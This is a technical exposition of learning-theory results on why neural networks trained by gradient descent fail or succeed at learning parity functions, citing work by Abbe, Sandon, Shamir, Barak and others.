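If the draw always gives the same function, CP is 1. Two random parities on $n$ bits are the same with probability $2^{-n}$. Their correlation is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP is $2^{-n}$. For random parities of degree 3 on 100 bits, CP is 1/161,700.

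Cross-predictability describes a typical target, while the SQ dimension depends on the largest uncorrelated set of functions in the class. Abbe and Sandon give an example where the two measures differ widely. Their class contains all $2^n$ parities and about $2^{n^2}$ functions that copy the first input bit except on $n$ inputs. The SQ dimension is still at least $2^n$, but a random member of the class is almost certainly one of the functions that nearly copy the first bit. Cross-predictability is therefore close to 1, and the typical target is easy to learn.

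The other quantity is the junk flow, JF, which measures how far gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin flips. It is the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the root-mean-square length of the gradient over examples in such a run. (Abbe and Sandon define it with the length of the average gradient, which is never larger, but their proof works only with the root-mean-square length.) The junk flow does not depend on the target and is at most $\gamma T A\sqrt{p}$ for $T$ steps and $p$ weights.

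They prove that the trained network's accuracy on a random target from the class is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The accuracy tends to one half if the first factor, $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$, is polynomial in $n$, the batches are large enough, and CP shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in $n$. This holds for every architecture and every initialization that does not depend on the target.

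The bound depends heavily on the batch size $m$. With $m = 1{,}000$, the last factor is at least 0.18, so the bound is below 100% only if the junk flow is less than about three times $\sigma$. This means the noise in one weight at one step would have to be comparable to the gradient movement of the whole run. The theorem is therefore mainly informative for full-batch GD or enormous batches. At $m = 1$ the bound is almost always vacuous, and it has to be, because Abbe and Sandon also show that SGD can learn parities from specially built starting weights.

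### How the proof works

The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights, one trained on labels from the target $F$ and the other on random labels. The random-label run has no information about $F$, so its accuracy is one half. The accuracy of the run trained on $F$ can exceed one half by at most the total variation distance between the two runs' distributions over final weights, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the two distributions are nearly the same, that accuracy must be close to one half too.

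Suppose for simplicity that every step uses the full gradient, and that both runs are at the same weights. After the next step, each run's weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their centres differ by $\gamma$ times the difference between the two gradients. If the centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the total variation distance between the distributions is at most $\Delta/(2\sigma)$. Even a little noise therefore makes the two distributions nearly indistinguishable when $\Delta$ is much smaller than $\sigma$.

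The total distance is at most the sum of the distances from each step. Abbe and Sandon measure each step's difference at the weights of the random-label run, because the weights of the real run gradually come to depend on the target $F$. The random-label weights do not depend on $F$, so the difference can be averaged over $F$ at every step, and the correlation between targets bounds that average.

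The averaging step gives the factor $\mathrm{CP}^{1/4}$ for a general class, which Parseval's identity improves to $\mathrm{CP}^{1/2} = 2^{-n/2}$ for parities. A network with a million weights and 100 input bits, trained for a million full-gradient steps with $\gamma = 0.01$, $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, has a junk flow of at most $10^7$. Its advantage over guessing on a random parity is therefore at most $10^{13}\times2^{-50}$, or about 0.009, so its accuracy is below 51%. With 200 input bits, the advantage is below $10^{-17}$.

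Abbe and Sandon's theorem for parities covers networks of polynomial size trained for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, with a learning rate and clipping range of at most $2^{n/10}$ and a noise variance of at least $2^{-n/10}$. For large enough $n$, such a network cannot learn parities with accuracy $\tfrac12 + 2^{-n/10}$. The steps, the learning rate and the clipping range each add at most $0.1n$ to the exponent in the bound, and dividing by $\sigma$ adds at most $0.05n$. Multiplying by $2^{-n/2}$ then leaves at most $2^{-0.15n}$ times the square root of the number of weights. For a million weights, this falls below $2^{-n/10}$ once $n$ reaches about 200. At that length, the theorem covers about a million steps with noise of standard deviation 0.001, and accuracy stays within one in a million of chance.

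Noise of magnitude $2^{-n/10}$ in the weights is enough to make gradient descent fail. If instead each label were wrong with probability $2^{-n/10}$, Gaussian elimination would still work, because for large $n$ a sample of a few hundred more than $n$ examples would almost certainly contain no wrong labels.

### Why the limits are needed

Each limit in the theorem rules out a workaround. With an unlimited number of weights, a designer could include a separate section of the network for every possible parity, and training would only have to select one. With unlimited steps, the weights might eventually compute the target by chance. A huge learning rate could magnify the exponentially small part of the gradient that depends on the target. Without the clipping range, a designer could give some weights an enormous effect on the output, which amounts to raising the learning rate.

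Without noise, a designer could start parts of the network exactly at local maxima of the loss. The tiny target-dependent part of the first gradient could then determine which way those parts move, and its effect could grow over later steps. With noise, a much larger random perturbation determines the direction instead.

Ordinary training usually has moderate limits on all of these, apart from the noise and the batch size. Most training runs don't add Gaussian noise to the weights. Rounding errors are a natural substitute, but they are not independent Gaussian draws, so the theorem applies to an algorithm similar to low-precision GD but does not cover low-precision GD itself.

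Abbe and Sandon also have two negative results for SGD on single examples. One assumes that each weight has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, and that the number of weights updated per step grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. Under these assumptions, $2^{n/24}$ steps are not enough to learn parities. The limit on updates is restrictive, because real training normally updates every weight.

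The other result is closer to practice. It covers SGD with Gaussian noise added to the starting weights and to each update. The noise in each update scales as $\gamma^{3/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, so when $\gamma$ is small the noise is much smaller than the update. As $\gamma$ shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$, accuracy approaches one half, provided that the first three derivatives of the loss almost never become large. SGD with very small steps effectively averages over many examples before the weights have moved far, so it has much the same weakness as GD.

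### The shape of the loss surface

These results establish that training fails, but not where on the loss surface it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that local minima or saddle points were responsible. Furman and colleagues agree about local minima but not about saddle points, at least for tree tensor networks, where they can analyse the surface exactly.

A tree tensor network for parity represents the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). Each node combines two vectors using an adjustable table of eight numbers. With the right table, a node outputs the XOR of its inputs in the same form. A binary tree of $n-1$ such nodes computes the parity of all $n$ bits.

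Furman and colleagues' theorem that every local minimum is global applies to minimum-norm settings, which have the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. A computer has checked the proof. The minimum-norm condition is natural for training because gradient descent with infinitesimal steps stays at such settings if it starts at one, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) drives other starting points towards them exponentially fast.

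Without the condition, bad local minima can exist, and the paper constructs one in a network with three leaves. Even from that minimum, some continuous path reaches a lower loss without ever increasing it, though the loss must stay constant at first.

The remaining points where the gradient can vanish are rank-deficient, meaning that some connection in the tree carries fewer independent signals than it could, so a smaller network could compute the same function. For parity, one such point has every table entry equal to ½, which makes each node output (½, ½) for any input. The network then gives even odds on every input and does no better than guessing, though Furman and colleagues describe it as having learned the parity halfway.

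This point is a saddle, and an extremely flat one. Within a small distance $r$ of it, the loss can fall by at most

$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1},$$

where $C$ is a constant that may depend on $n$. For 64 bits and $r = 0.1$, the power of $r$ is $10^{-33}$. An ordinary saddle curves downwards in some direction, so the loss there falls in proportion to $r^2$.

The saddle is flat because the nodes multiply one another's outputs. The paper's proof constructs a descent path along which all $n-1$ nodes change together by an amount $t$, and the output changes in proportion to $t^{n-1}$. If even one node stays fixed, the changes to the others cancel out. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight slightly while the rest stay fixed, so at the saddle itself it gives no information about this path.

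This account may be compatible with the variance bound. The constant guess is also the best a network can do on random labels, so the part of the gradient that all parities share moves the network towards that guess. From there, further progress depends on the target-specific part of the gradient, which is tiny. But Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from a random start reaches this saddle, so the connection is only plausible.

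Much of the analysis does not carry over to ordinary networks. It assumes the squared loss over all inputs, a target the network can express exactly, and connections without loops. Furman and colleagues show that relaxing these assumptions can allow bad local minima, and other researchers have found such minima in some nonlinear networks. The mechanism behind the flat saddle also requires a long chain of multiplications, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer multiplies only two layers of weights. If such a network has a similar plateau on parity, the cause is more likely the weak correlation between the parity and the network's derivatives.

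## Why one fixed parity is hard from an ordinary random start

The bounds so far apply to a parity drawn at random from a large class, so they cannot explain why ordinary networks also fail on one fixed parity, such as the full parity. An algorithm could succeed on a fixed parity by always outputting it, so an explanation has to use some property of the network and its starting weights.

### Reordering the inputs

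*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses the symmetry of a random start. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit receives every input. Swapping inputs 1 and 2 throughout the data, and swapping the corresponding first-layer weights before training, leaves the values each unit computes unchanged. The gradients and the trained network are also the same, apart from the swap. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the swapped start is exactly as likely as the original, so the chance of learning a function doesn't depend on the order of its inputs.

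This property is equivariance: transforming the inputs transforms the learned function in the same way and changes nothing else. Formally, if $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the function that training produces from data $D$, and $g$ is a reordering, then

$$\mathcal{A}(D) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{A}(g(D)) \circ g$$

have the same probability distribution. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, the same holds when $g$ also flips the signs of some inputs. If it is Gaussian, $g$ can be any rotation. The inputs must reach the rest of the network only through the first-layer weights.

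A network that learns the parity of the first 50 of 100 bits with probability one half must then learn each of the $10^{29}$ parities of degree 50 with the same probability. The bounds for random targets rule this out, so every parity of degree 50 is hard to learn.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure the effect by the alignment $\mathcal{C}$ of a target $f$. It is the largest average squared correlation that any one function of mean square 1 can have with the reordered and sign-flipped copies of $f$. In terms of Fourier coefficients,

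$$\mathcal{C} = \max_k \binom{n}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k}\hat f(S)^2 ,$$

which for a parity of degree $k$ is one divided by the number of parities of that degree. Now run noisy gradient descent for $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$ and noise $\sigma$, clipping the vector of the network's derivatives to length $R$. The probability that the squared loss ends up at least $\varepsilon$ below that of a network that always outputs zero is at most

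$$\frac{\gamma R\sqrt{T\,\mathcal{C}}}{2\sigma} + \frac{\mathcal{C}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a parity of degree 50 on 100 bits, with a million steps, $\gamma = 0.01$, $R = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, the chance of improving the loss by 0.01 is at most about 1 in 60,000. For the full parity, $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 and the bound is five billion, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà also prove a converse. Together, the two results show that on uniform sign strings, fully connected networks with independent, symmetric starting weights can efficiently weakly learn a function if and only if it has a non-negligible Fourier coefficient (at least one over a polynomial in $n$) whose degree stays within a bounded distance of 0 or $n$ as $n$ grows. The majority vote of all $n$ bits qualifies, since its coefficient at each single bit is about $0.8/\sqrt n$, but a parity of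 half the bits does not. Two layers are enough to weakly learn every function that qualifies, so extra depth does not enlarge the set of weakly learnable functions.

The characterization classes the full parity as learnable, but it only requires that some symmetric starting distribution work, and the proof uses weights of +1, −1 and sometimes 0. It does not settle what happens from a Gaussian start, which failed in the experiments, so the two results don't conflict. Symmetry does not explain the failure, because reordering the inputs leaves the full parity unchanged and flipping signs can at most reverse its sign. A Gaussian start adds equivariance under all rotations, but the theorem only applies to rotations that preserve the input distribution. For sign strings, the only such rotations are reorderings with sign flips.

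For some other single functions, sign flips alone are enough to prove hardness. Pozdnyakov applies the argument to the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers divisible by a square greater than 1 and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. As a function of a number's binary digits, it has no large Fourier coefficient, so its sign-flipped copies have little in common. A parity, by contrast, has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. Pozdnyakov proves that a fully connected network of any depth and width, with a Gaussian start and $d$ digits of input, has a chance below $\exp(-A d^{1/10})$ of weakly learning the Möbius function by noisy gradient descent with polynomial parameters. This bound shrinks slowly, since $1{,}000^{1/10}$ is only about 2. The theorem does not cover a transformer with a learned encoding of the digits, trained by SGD, though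 Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too.

The method has limits that matter in practice. Abbe and Boix-Adserà point out that it requires added noise, and that real data rarely look the same after a reordering of the inputs. (They also prove a result for SGD without added noise, but it concerns a sum modulo 8 and assumes that learning parity with noise is hard.)

### Random thresholds and the full parity

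Shoshani and Shamir settle the Gaussian case for a simple kind of training. They take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and the linear loss, also known as the correlation loss,

$$F_S = -\,\mathbb{E}[N(x)\,p_S(x)],$$

which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. The gradient with respect to the weights $w_j$ of one hidden unit, whose output weight is $u_j$, is

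$$-u_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_S(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{w_j\cdot x+b_j>0\}\,x\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so it is a threshold function of the inputs. Multiplying $p_S$ by $x_i$ adds bit $i$ to $S$ or removes it. Each gradient entry is therefore $-u_j$ times a Fourier coefficient of a threshold function, taken at a set that differs from $S$ by one bit.

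Such coefficients can be fairly large. If a unit has 101 inputs, equal weights and no bias, it switches on by majority vote, and its coefficient at the full set has magnitude about 0.04. Shoshani and Shamir prove that unequal weights are very different. For independent Gaussian weights and no bias, the average squared coefficient at $S$ is below

$$6\,e^{-|S|/4}.$$

With 101 bits, the root-mean-square coefficient is at most 0.000008, about 5,000 times smaller than for equal weights.

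With equal weights, $w\cdot x$ depends only on how many inputs are −1, and the parity alternates from one count to the next. Most of the contributions to the unit's correlation with the parity cancel, but some remain because the threshold falls between two counts. With unequal weights, inputs with the same count can fall on both sides of the threshold. This happens for many counts, so both values of the parity are nearly equally common on each side. In an extreme case, a unit has weights 1.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The first input alone decides whether the unit is on, so its on/off state has exactly zero correlation with the parity of all three inputs.

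The squared coefficient is an average over two independent inputs $x$ and $y$, and the proof averages over the weights first. The chance that a random $w$ gives a positive sum on both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so it is a power series in $x\cdot y/n$. The products $x_iy_i$ are random signs, and each term in the expansion of $(x\cdot y)^j$ multiplies only $j$ of them. If $j<|S|$, no term includes every bit in $S$, so the power has zero correlation with the parity. Only powers of at least $|S|$ remain, and these are tiny because $x\cdot y/n$ is usually about $1/\sqrt n$.

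Training could still succeed after starting with a small gradient, because some weights have large gradients, such as equal weights on the bits in $S$. Shoshani and Shamir show that training is very unlikely to find them. They compare the real run with an altered one that replaces every gradient shorter than $\varepsilon = e^{-|S|/18}$ with zero. Both runs add Gaussian noise at each step, which makes them nearly indistinguishable. The altered run is a random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients. At any step, a random walk from a Gaussian start is in such a region with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so it almost certainly never reaches one in $T$ steps.

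The resulting theorem applies to any fixed $S$ when there are at least 30 inputs and

$$|S| \ge 72\,\max\{\ln(6mn\sigma),\ \ln(5mn\sigma^2(T+1))\},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of both the starting weights and the noise. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$,

$$|F_S| < e^{-|S|/18}$$

with probability at least $1-\big(\tfrac{\gamma\sqrt T}{2\sigma}+T+2\big)e^{-|S|/18}$. So unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponential in $|S|$, the network learns essentially nothing.

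The constants are large, however. With 2,000 inputs, a width of 1,000, $\sigma = 1$ and a million steps, the condition requires $|S|\ge 2{,}156$, which is more bits than the input has. The full parity first meets the condition at 2,161 inputs, where the loss is already within $10^{-52}$ of zero. Smaller starting weights reduce this number somewhat, to 1,608 inputs with the common choice $\sigma = 1/\sqrt n$. Networks in experiments fail at around 30 to 50 bits, so the theorem explains the trend but not where they fail.

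The noise is also much larger than in ordinary training. Each step adds noise as large as the starting weights, so after a million steps a typical weight is about 1,000 times its original size. But the noise alone doesn't explain the failure, because the theorem still applies at very high learning rates. With 2,161 inputs, $\sigma = 1$ and a learning rate of a billion, the noise would be negligible next to the update from a gradient of ordinary size, yet the bound on the loss would fail with probability less than $10^{-40}$.

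I would emphasize the restriction to the linear loss more, because the proof requires the weights to stay spherically symmetric, meaning equally likely to point in any direction.

With the squared loss, the part of the gradient that does not depend on the label also moves the weights, and in a wide network it can break this symmetry. For a single ReLU unit, it only shrinks the weights towards zero, which preserves the symmetry, and Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result in this case. A single unit cannot compute a parity, but for an even degree of at least 4, suitable weights reduce the loss from 1 to at most $1-1/(8|S|^2)$. Training reduces the loss by only an exponentially small amount. The case of squared loss with a full hidden layer remains open, as does SGD.

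Barzilai and Shamir give a reason to expect the same behaviour from SGD without added noise. When SGD trains a single unit on one example at a time, each step changes the weights by a multiple of the current input, so after $T$ steps

$$w_T = w_0 - \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t x_t ,$$

where $a_t$ depends on the loss. If the $a_t$ were constants and the inputs Gaussian, this would be exactly a random walk, and the cosine of the angle between $w_T$ and any fixed direction would stay near $1/\sqrt n$. Barzilai and Shamir prove that this remains roughly true for the real $a_t$, as long as the average gradient is tiny and rare examples do not dominate the updates. This is how they obtain their hardness result for periodic functions, and the full parity is itself a periodic function of the number of inputs equal to −1.

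### Weights of exactly +1 or −1

The Gaussian distribution matters more than one might expect. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that a network can learn the full parity efficiently if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability. These weights are random and contain no information about the target, but they satisfy an identity that Gaussian weights do not:

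$$\prod_{j=1}^n w_jx_j = (-1)^{(n-w\cdot x)/2}.$$

The weighted sum $w\cdot x$ in each hidden unit equals $n$ minus twice the number of positions where $w$ and $x$ differ, so it determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that depends only on the unit's weights.

Gradient descent can use this in a single step. Suppose the output weights start at zero and training changes only them. With the correlation loss, the output weight of unit $i$ becomes

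$$v_i = \gamma\,\Delta\prod_{j=1}^n w_{ij},$$

where $\Delta$ is the correlation between the full parity and $[x_1+\dots+x_n+b]_+$. Apart from the common factor $\gamma\Delta$, each output weight is now the parity of that unit's own hidden weights.

With four inputs and no bias, $\Delta$ is $-\tfrac14$. Suppose the network has 16 hidden units, one for each pattern of weight signs. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), only five units are on. The unit with four positive weights outputs 4 and has output weight $-\gamma/4$, and the four units with one negative weight each output 2 and have output weight $+\gamma/4$. The network's output is therefore $-\gamma + 2\gamma = \gamma$. By symmetry, it outputs exactly $\gamma$ times the parity on every other input.

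For longer inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that on the order of $n^4$ random ReLU units, rather than all $2^n$ patterns, are enough for the network to classify every input correctly after one full-gradient step, except with exponentially small probability. If the units' outputs are capped at 5, on the order of $n^2$ are enough. For a parity that leaves out $a$ of the inputs, with $a$ fixed, the number of ReLU units rises to about $n^{4+2\lceil a/2\rceil}$. SGD with any batch size also works in polynomially many steps. A separate result covers SGD on both layers with the hinge loss for the full parity.

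The same kind of network fails from a Gaussian start. Abbe and colleagues measure the gradient alignment, which is the average squared distance between the gradient on the target and the gradient on coin-flip labels. This average is over starting weights for a fixed target, unlike the gradient variance in the previous section, which is over targets for fixed weights. The alignment is exponentially small in $n$ for Gaussian weights and any parity of at least half the bits. Noisy full-batch GD with the correlation loss then has an accuracy of at most $\tfrac12 + e^{-\Omega(n)}$, unless the width, the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large. The noise can be much smaller than the starting weights, unlike in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem. But the constants are unspecified, so this result does not predict failure at any particular input length either.

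Weights of +1 or −1 with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ fall between the two cases. Without the noise, the possible values of $w\cdot x$ are 2 apart. The noise shifts $w\cdot x$ by about $\sigma\sqrt n$, so for any fixed $\sigma$ the values blur together as $n$ grows. Abbe and colleagues prove that learning the full parity still works when $\sigma$ is at most a constant divided by $n$, and fails when $\sigma$ is above some constant. They leave the range in between open.

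The experiments go beyond the theorems by training all layers of a network with three hidden layers (512, 512 and 64 ReLU units). The target was the full parity of 50 bits, and training used SGD with batches of 64 and the hinge loss.

| Starting weights, before rescaling | Did the network learn? |
|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | Yes |
| +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 or 0.2 | To some extent |
| +1 or −1, plus uniform noise with σ = 0.1 | Yes |
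| +1 or −1, plus uniform noise with σ = 1 | No |
| +1 or −1, with a fifth, a third or half of the weights set to 0 | No |
| −2, −1, 1 or 2 | No |

The last two rows show that discrete weights alone are not enough. A zero weight removes an input from the sum, and with a mixture of 1s and 2s, the sum no longer determines the parity. With 100 to 200 bits, even Gaussian noise of 0.1 prevented learning, as the blurring argument suggests. A two-layer network with the squared loss behaved similarly, which is some evidence that the correlation loss used in the proofs does not cause the failure. For sparse parities of degree 3 and 5, the choice of starting weights made no significant difference.

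Starting weights of +1 or −1 do not help with a typical hidden subset, however. These weights are independent and symmetric, so Abbe and Boix-Adserà's bound still applies, and a parity of 50 bits out of 100 is as hard as before. The parities that become learnable are those that leave out only a few inputs. Only 166,751 parities on 100 bits leave out three or fewer, so a learner could also find the right one by trying them all.

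## What makes some parities learnable in practice

Ordinary networks do learn some parities. The lower bounds assume that there are very many candidate parities, that the label is a single parity, that the inputs are uniformly random, and that training uses no labels except the final answer. Networks can succeed when one of these assumptions fails. (Nearly full parities are a separate case, which depends on starting weights of exactly +1 or −1.)

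### Few relevant bits

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ parities of degree $k$ on $n$ bits, and the lower bound on statistical queries is proportional to this number. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 candidates, which gives the following for 50 bits.

| Degree $k$ | Candidate parities | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 2 |
| 10 | about $10^{10}$ | about a million |
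| 25 | about $1.3\times10^{14}$ | about 13 billion |

When $k$ is fixed, the number of candidates grows only as $n^k$, so the bound allows learning in polynomial time.

Standard networks achieve roughly this scaling on small problems, although nothing in their design favours sparse parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. The networks ranged from ordinary ReLU networks with up to 1,000 hidden units to a single unit with a sine activation. The experiments used three loss functions, three distributions of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional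 to $k$. Transformers succeeded too, but only with batches of at least 16.

Requiring a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate to succeed is a lenient standard, and even the largest of these problems has only 27,405 candidates. The exponent also got worse on larger inputs. So the experiments support the $n^k$ scaling for small problems but don't establish it in general.

### Progress during the plateau

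In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Three observations suggest that SGD was not searching randomly for the right bits, although the pattern resembles random search. A random search is as likely to succeed at the first step as at any later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Finally, widening the network helped only up to a point, whereas a random search with more units would have more chances to succeed.

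Some parities are learnable in practice because gradient entries are slightly but consistently larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones. For one ReLU unit with equal weights under the correlation loss, each gradient entry is, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off state, as in the previous section. The coefficient has degree $k-1$ for a relevant bit and $k+1$ for an irrelevant one. The unit switches on by majority vote, and majority votes have larger coefficients at lower degrees, so the relevant bits have larger gradient entries. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

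With 51 inputs and $k = 4$, the gradient entries have magnitude 0.0011 for relevant bits and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. The random error on a single example is about 0.7, so reducing it to the size of the larger entries requires averaging over roughly 400,000 examples. In general, the gap between the two magnitudes is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Each example requires computation on all $n$ inputs, so the total computation is about $n^k$.

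SGD with small batches never computes such an average explicitly, but many small steps can have a similar effect. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while the loss was still flat, and distinguished these runs from training on random labels.

A simplified network shows why the end of the plateau is so abrupt. It divides the inputs into $k$ blocks, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies together one weighted sum per block. All weights start at 1. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for irrelevant weights, and every relevant weight $w$ grows at the rate

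$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

For $k = 3$, the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$, which grows from 1 to 2 in the first half of the total time and then without limit in the second half. The accuracy hardly changes until $w$ is large enough to stand out from the irrelevant weights in its block. With 10,000 inputs per block, the network's accuracy is below 51% for about 97% of the time it takes to reach perfect accuracy.

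Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks covers fewer cases than their experiments. It assumes even $k$, a particular choice of +1 and −1 starting weights, and batches of more than $n^k$ examples, enough to reveal the relevant bits in a single step. Gaussian starting weights and small batches also work in practice, but Barak and colleagues had no proof for them.

### Targets with intermediate terms

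A network can also learn a high-degree parity more easily if the target includes simpler terms that lead up to it. Compare

$$f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both functions depend on the same three bits. For $g$, the gradient entry for $x_1$ is the Fourier coefficient at $\{2,3\}$ of the unit's on/off state, which is of order $1/n$ at a random start. The entries for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equally small, so none of the three bits is easy to find first.

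For $f$, the term $x_1$ immediately gives the weight on $x_1$ a large gradient. The term $x_1x_2$ contributes the unit's coefficient at $\{1\}$ to the gradient for the weight on $x_2$. This coefficient starts at about $1/\sqrt n$ and becomes large once the unit depends strongly on $x_1$. The gradient for the weight on $x_3$ then grows in the same way from the coefficient at $\{1,2\}$, which is ¼, for instance, for a unit that is on only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both +1.

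In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) say that a function has this property if every term of degree 2 or more contains another term of the function with exactly one variable fewer, and the coefficients are neither very small nor very large. They prove that a network with quadratic units and random connections, trained one layer at a time, learns such functions in time polynomial in the number of inputs and terms.

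The experiment used a more standard network, with five ReLU layers and 30 inputs. It learned the ten-term staircase from $x_1$ up to $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ almost perfectly, picking up the lower-degree terms first. With the same settings, it learned nothing when the target was $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ alone.

Leap complexity extends the idea to staircases with some steps missing. When a function's terms are put in order, each term introduces some number of new variables, possibly zero. The leap is the largest of these numbers, using the order that makes it smallest. It is 1 for $f$ and 3 for $g$. For $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ it is 2, because the second term introduces two new variables.

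Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the number of SGD steps on fresh examples is about

$$n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)}$$

for almost all functions of a fixed number of variables. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives 100 steps for $f$ and 10,000 for $g$. The paper proves a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, with a modified form of SGD. In a simulation on 100 random signs, a network learned a four-term function of degree 14 whose largest leap was 5. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group of variables.

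These results do not contradict the bounds for parities, because the labels contain more information. The function $f$ is correlated with $x_1$, while $g$ is uncorrelated with any single bit or pair of bits. The degrees of the extra terms also matter. A staircase that begins at a high degree and ends at the full parity is easy to learn from statistical queries, since a learner can start from the full parity and remove one bit at a time. But the 2021 paper conjectures that ordinary networks cannot learn it if too many of the lower steps are missing.

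### Input distributions and curricula

Different parities are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. Under other input distributions they can be correlated, which makes a partly correct guess useful.

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses an input distribution under which each relevant bit correlates with the label. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the bits in $S$ are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. The degree $k$ is odd, so the label equals every relevant bit in these examples. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, while every irrelevant bit has a correlation of 0.

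This difference appears in the first gradient step. Daniely and Malach prove that the step leaves some hidden units with substantial weights on the relevant bits and almost none on the others. Later steps combine these units into the parity. The network also learns the uniform half of the examples, which it could not do by copying one of the relevant bits. They also prove that methods that only adjust a weighted sum of fixed features need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights for some parity in the class, so the network's advantage comes from changing its features.

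The theorem requires $k$ to be at most a constant times $n^{1/10}$. If that constant were 1, a parity of three bits would need at least 59,049 input bits. A more basic limitation is that the input distribution depends on $S$. Any two bits in $S$ agree on three quarters of the examples, while any other pair agrees on half, so anyone could find $S$ from the inputs without the labels.

Parities are easier to learn when the input bits are biased. Suppose each bit is independently −1 with probability 5% and +1 otherwise, regardless of the target parity. The average of a bit is then 0.9. For a parity of degree $k$, the average of $y\,x_i$ is $0.9^{k-1}$ if bit $i$ is relevant and $0.9^{k+1}$ if it is not. With $k = 10$, these averages are 0.387 and 0.314, and about 10,000 examples are enough to identify the relevant bits among 50. With uniform inputs, both averages are zero, so they can't be used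 to narrow down the roughly $10^{10}$ possible parities.

A model can learn which bits are relevant from biased examples without learning the parity itself. A rule that outputs +1 when all ten relevant bits are +1, and −1 otherwise, is correct on 92% of the biased inputs but only 50.1% of uniform ones. This is a reason to train on uniform examples after the biased ones. Training on easier examples first is called a curriculum. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, prove that a good choice of two or more distributions with independent bits greatly reduces the computation needed to learn parities of degree $k$ by SGD. They also describe a class of functions, Hamming mixtures, for which no fixed number of such distributions helps.

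The order of the training data can also affect which parities a network learns. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies mixtures of dense inputs and sparse ones, in which most bits have the same value. For some of these mixtures, a two-layer network can learn parities of fairly high degree if it trains on the sparse inputs first. If the mixture is unordered, no fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, can learn these parities by noisy gradient descent in the same number of steps. Unlike earlier results, this one does not need an unusually large learning rate.

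### Training on intermediate steps

A high-degree parity can be computed as a sequence of degree-2 parities. For $S = \{1,3,4\}$, the sequence is $x_1$, then $x_1x_3$, then $x_1x_3x_4$, where each new value is the product of the previous value and one more input. If training supplies all of these values as labels, the learner has at most $n$ candidates for the next input at each step. For 25 relevant bits out of 50, that is at most 1,250 candidates in total, compared with $1.3\times10^{14}$ possible subsets.

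*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that intermediate labels help a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Learning parities of half the input bits takes a polynomial number of gradient updates with these labels and an exponential number without them.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* extends the result to a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought). The steps form a tree in which the network multiplies pairs of relevant bits, then pairs of those products, and so on. Its attention layer takes a weighted average of earlier positions, and training has to find which two positions to use at each step.

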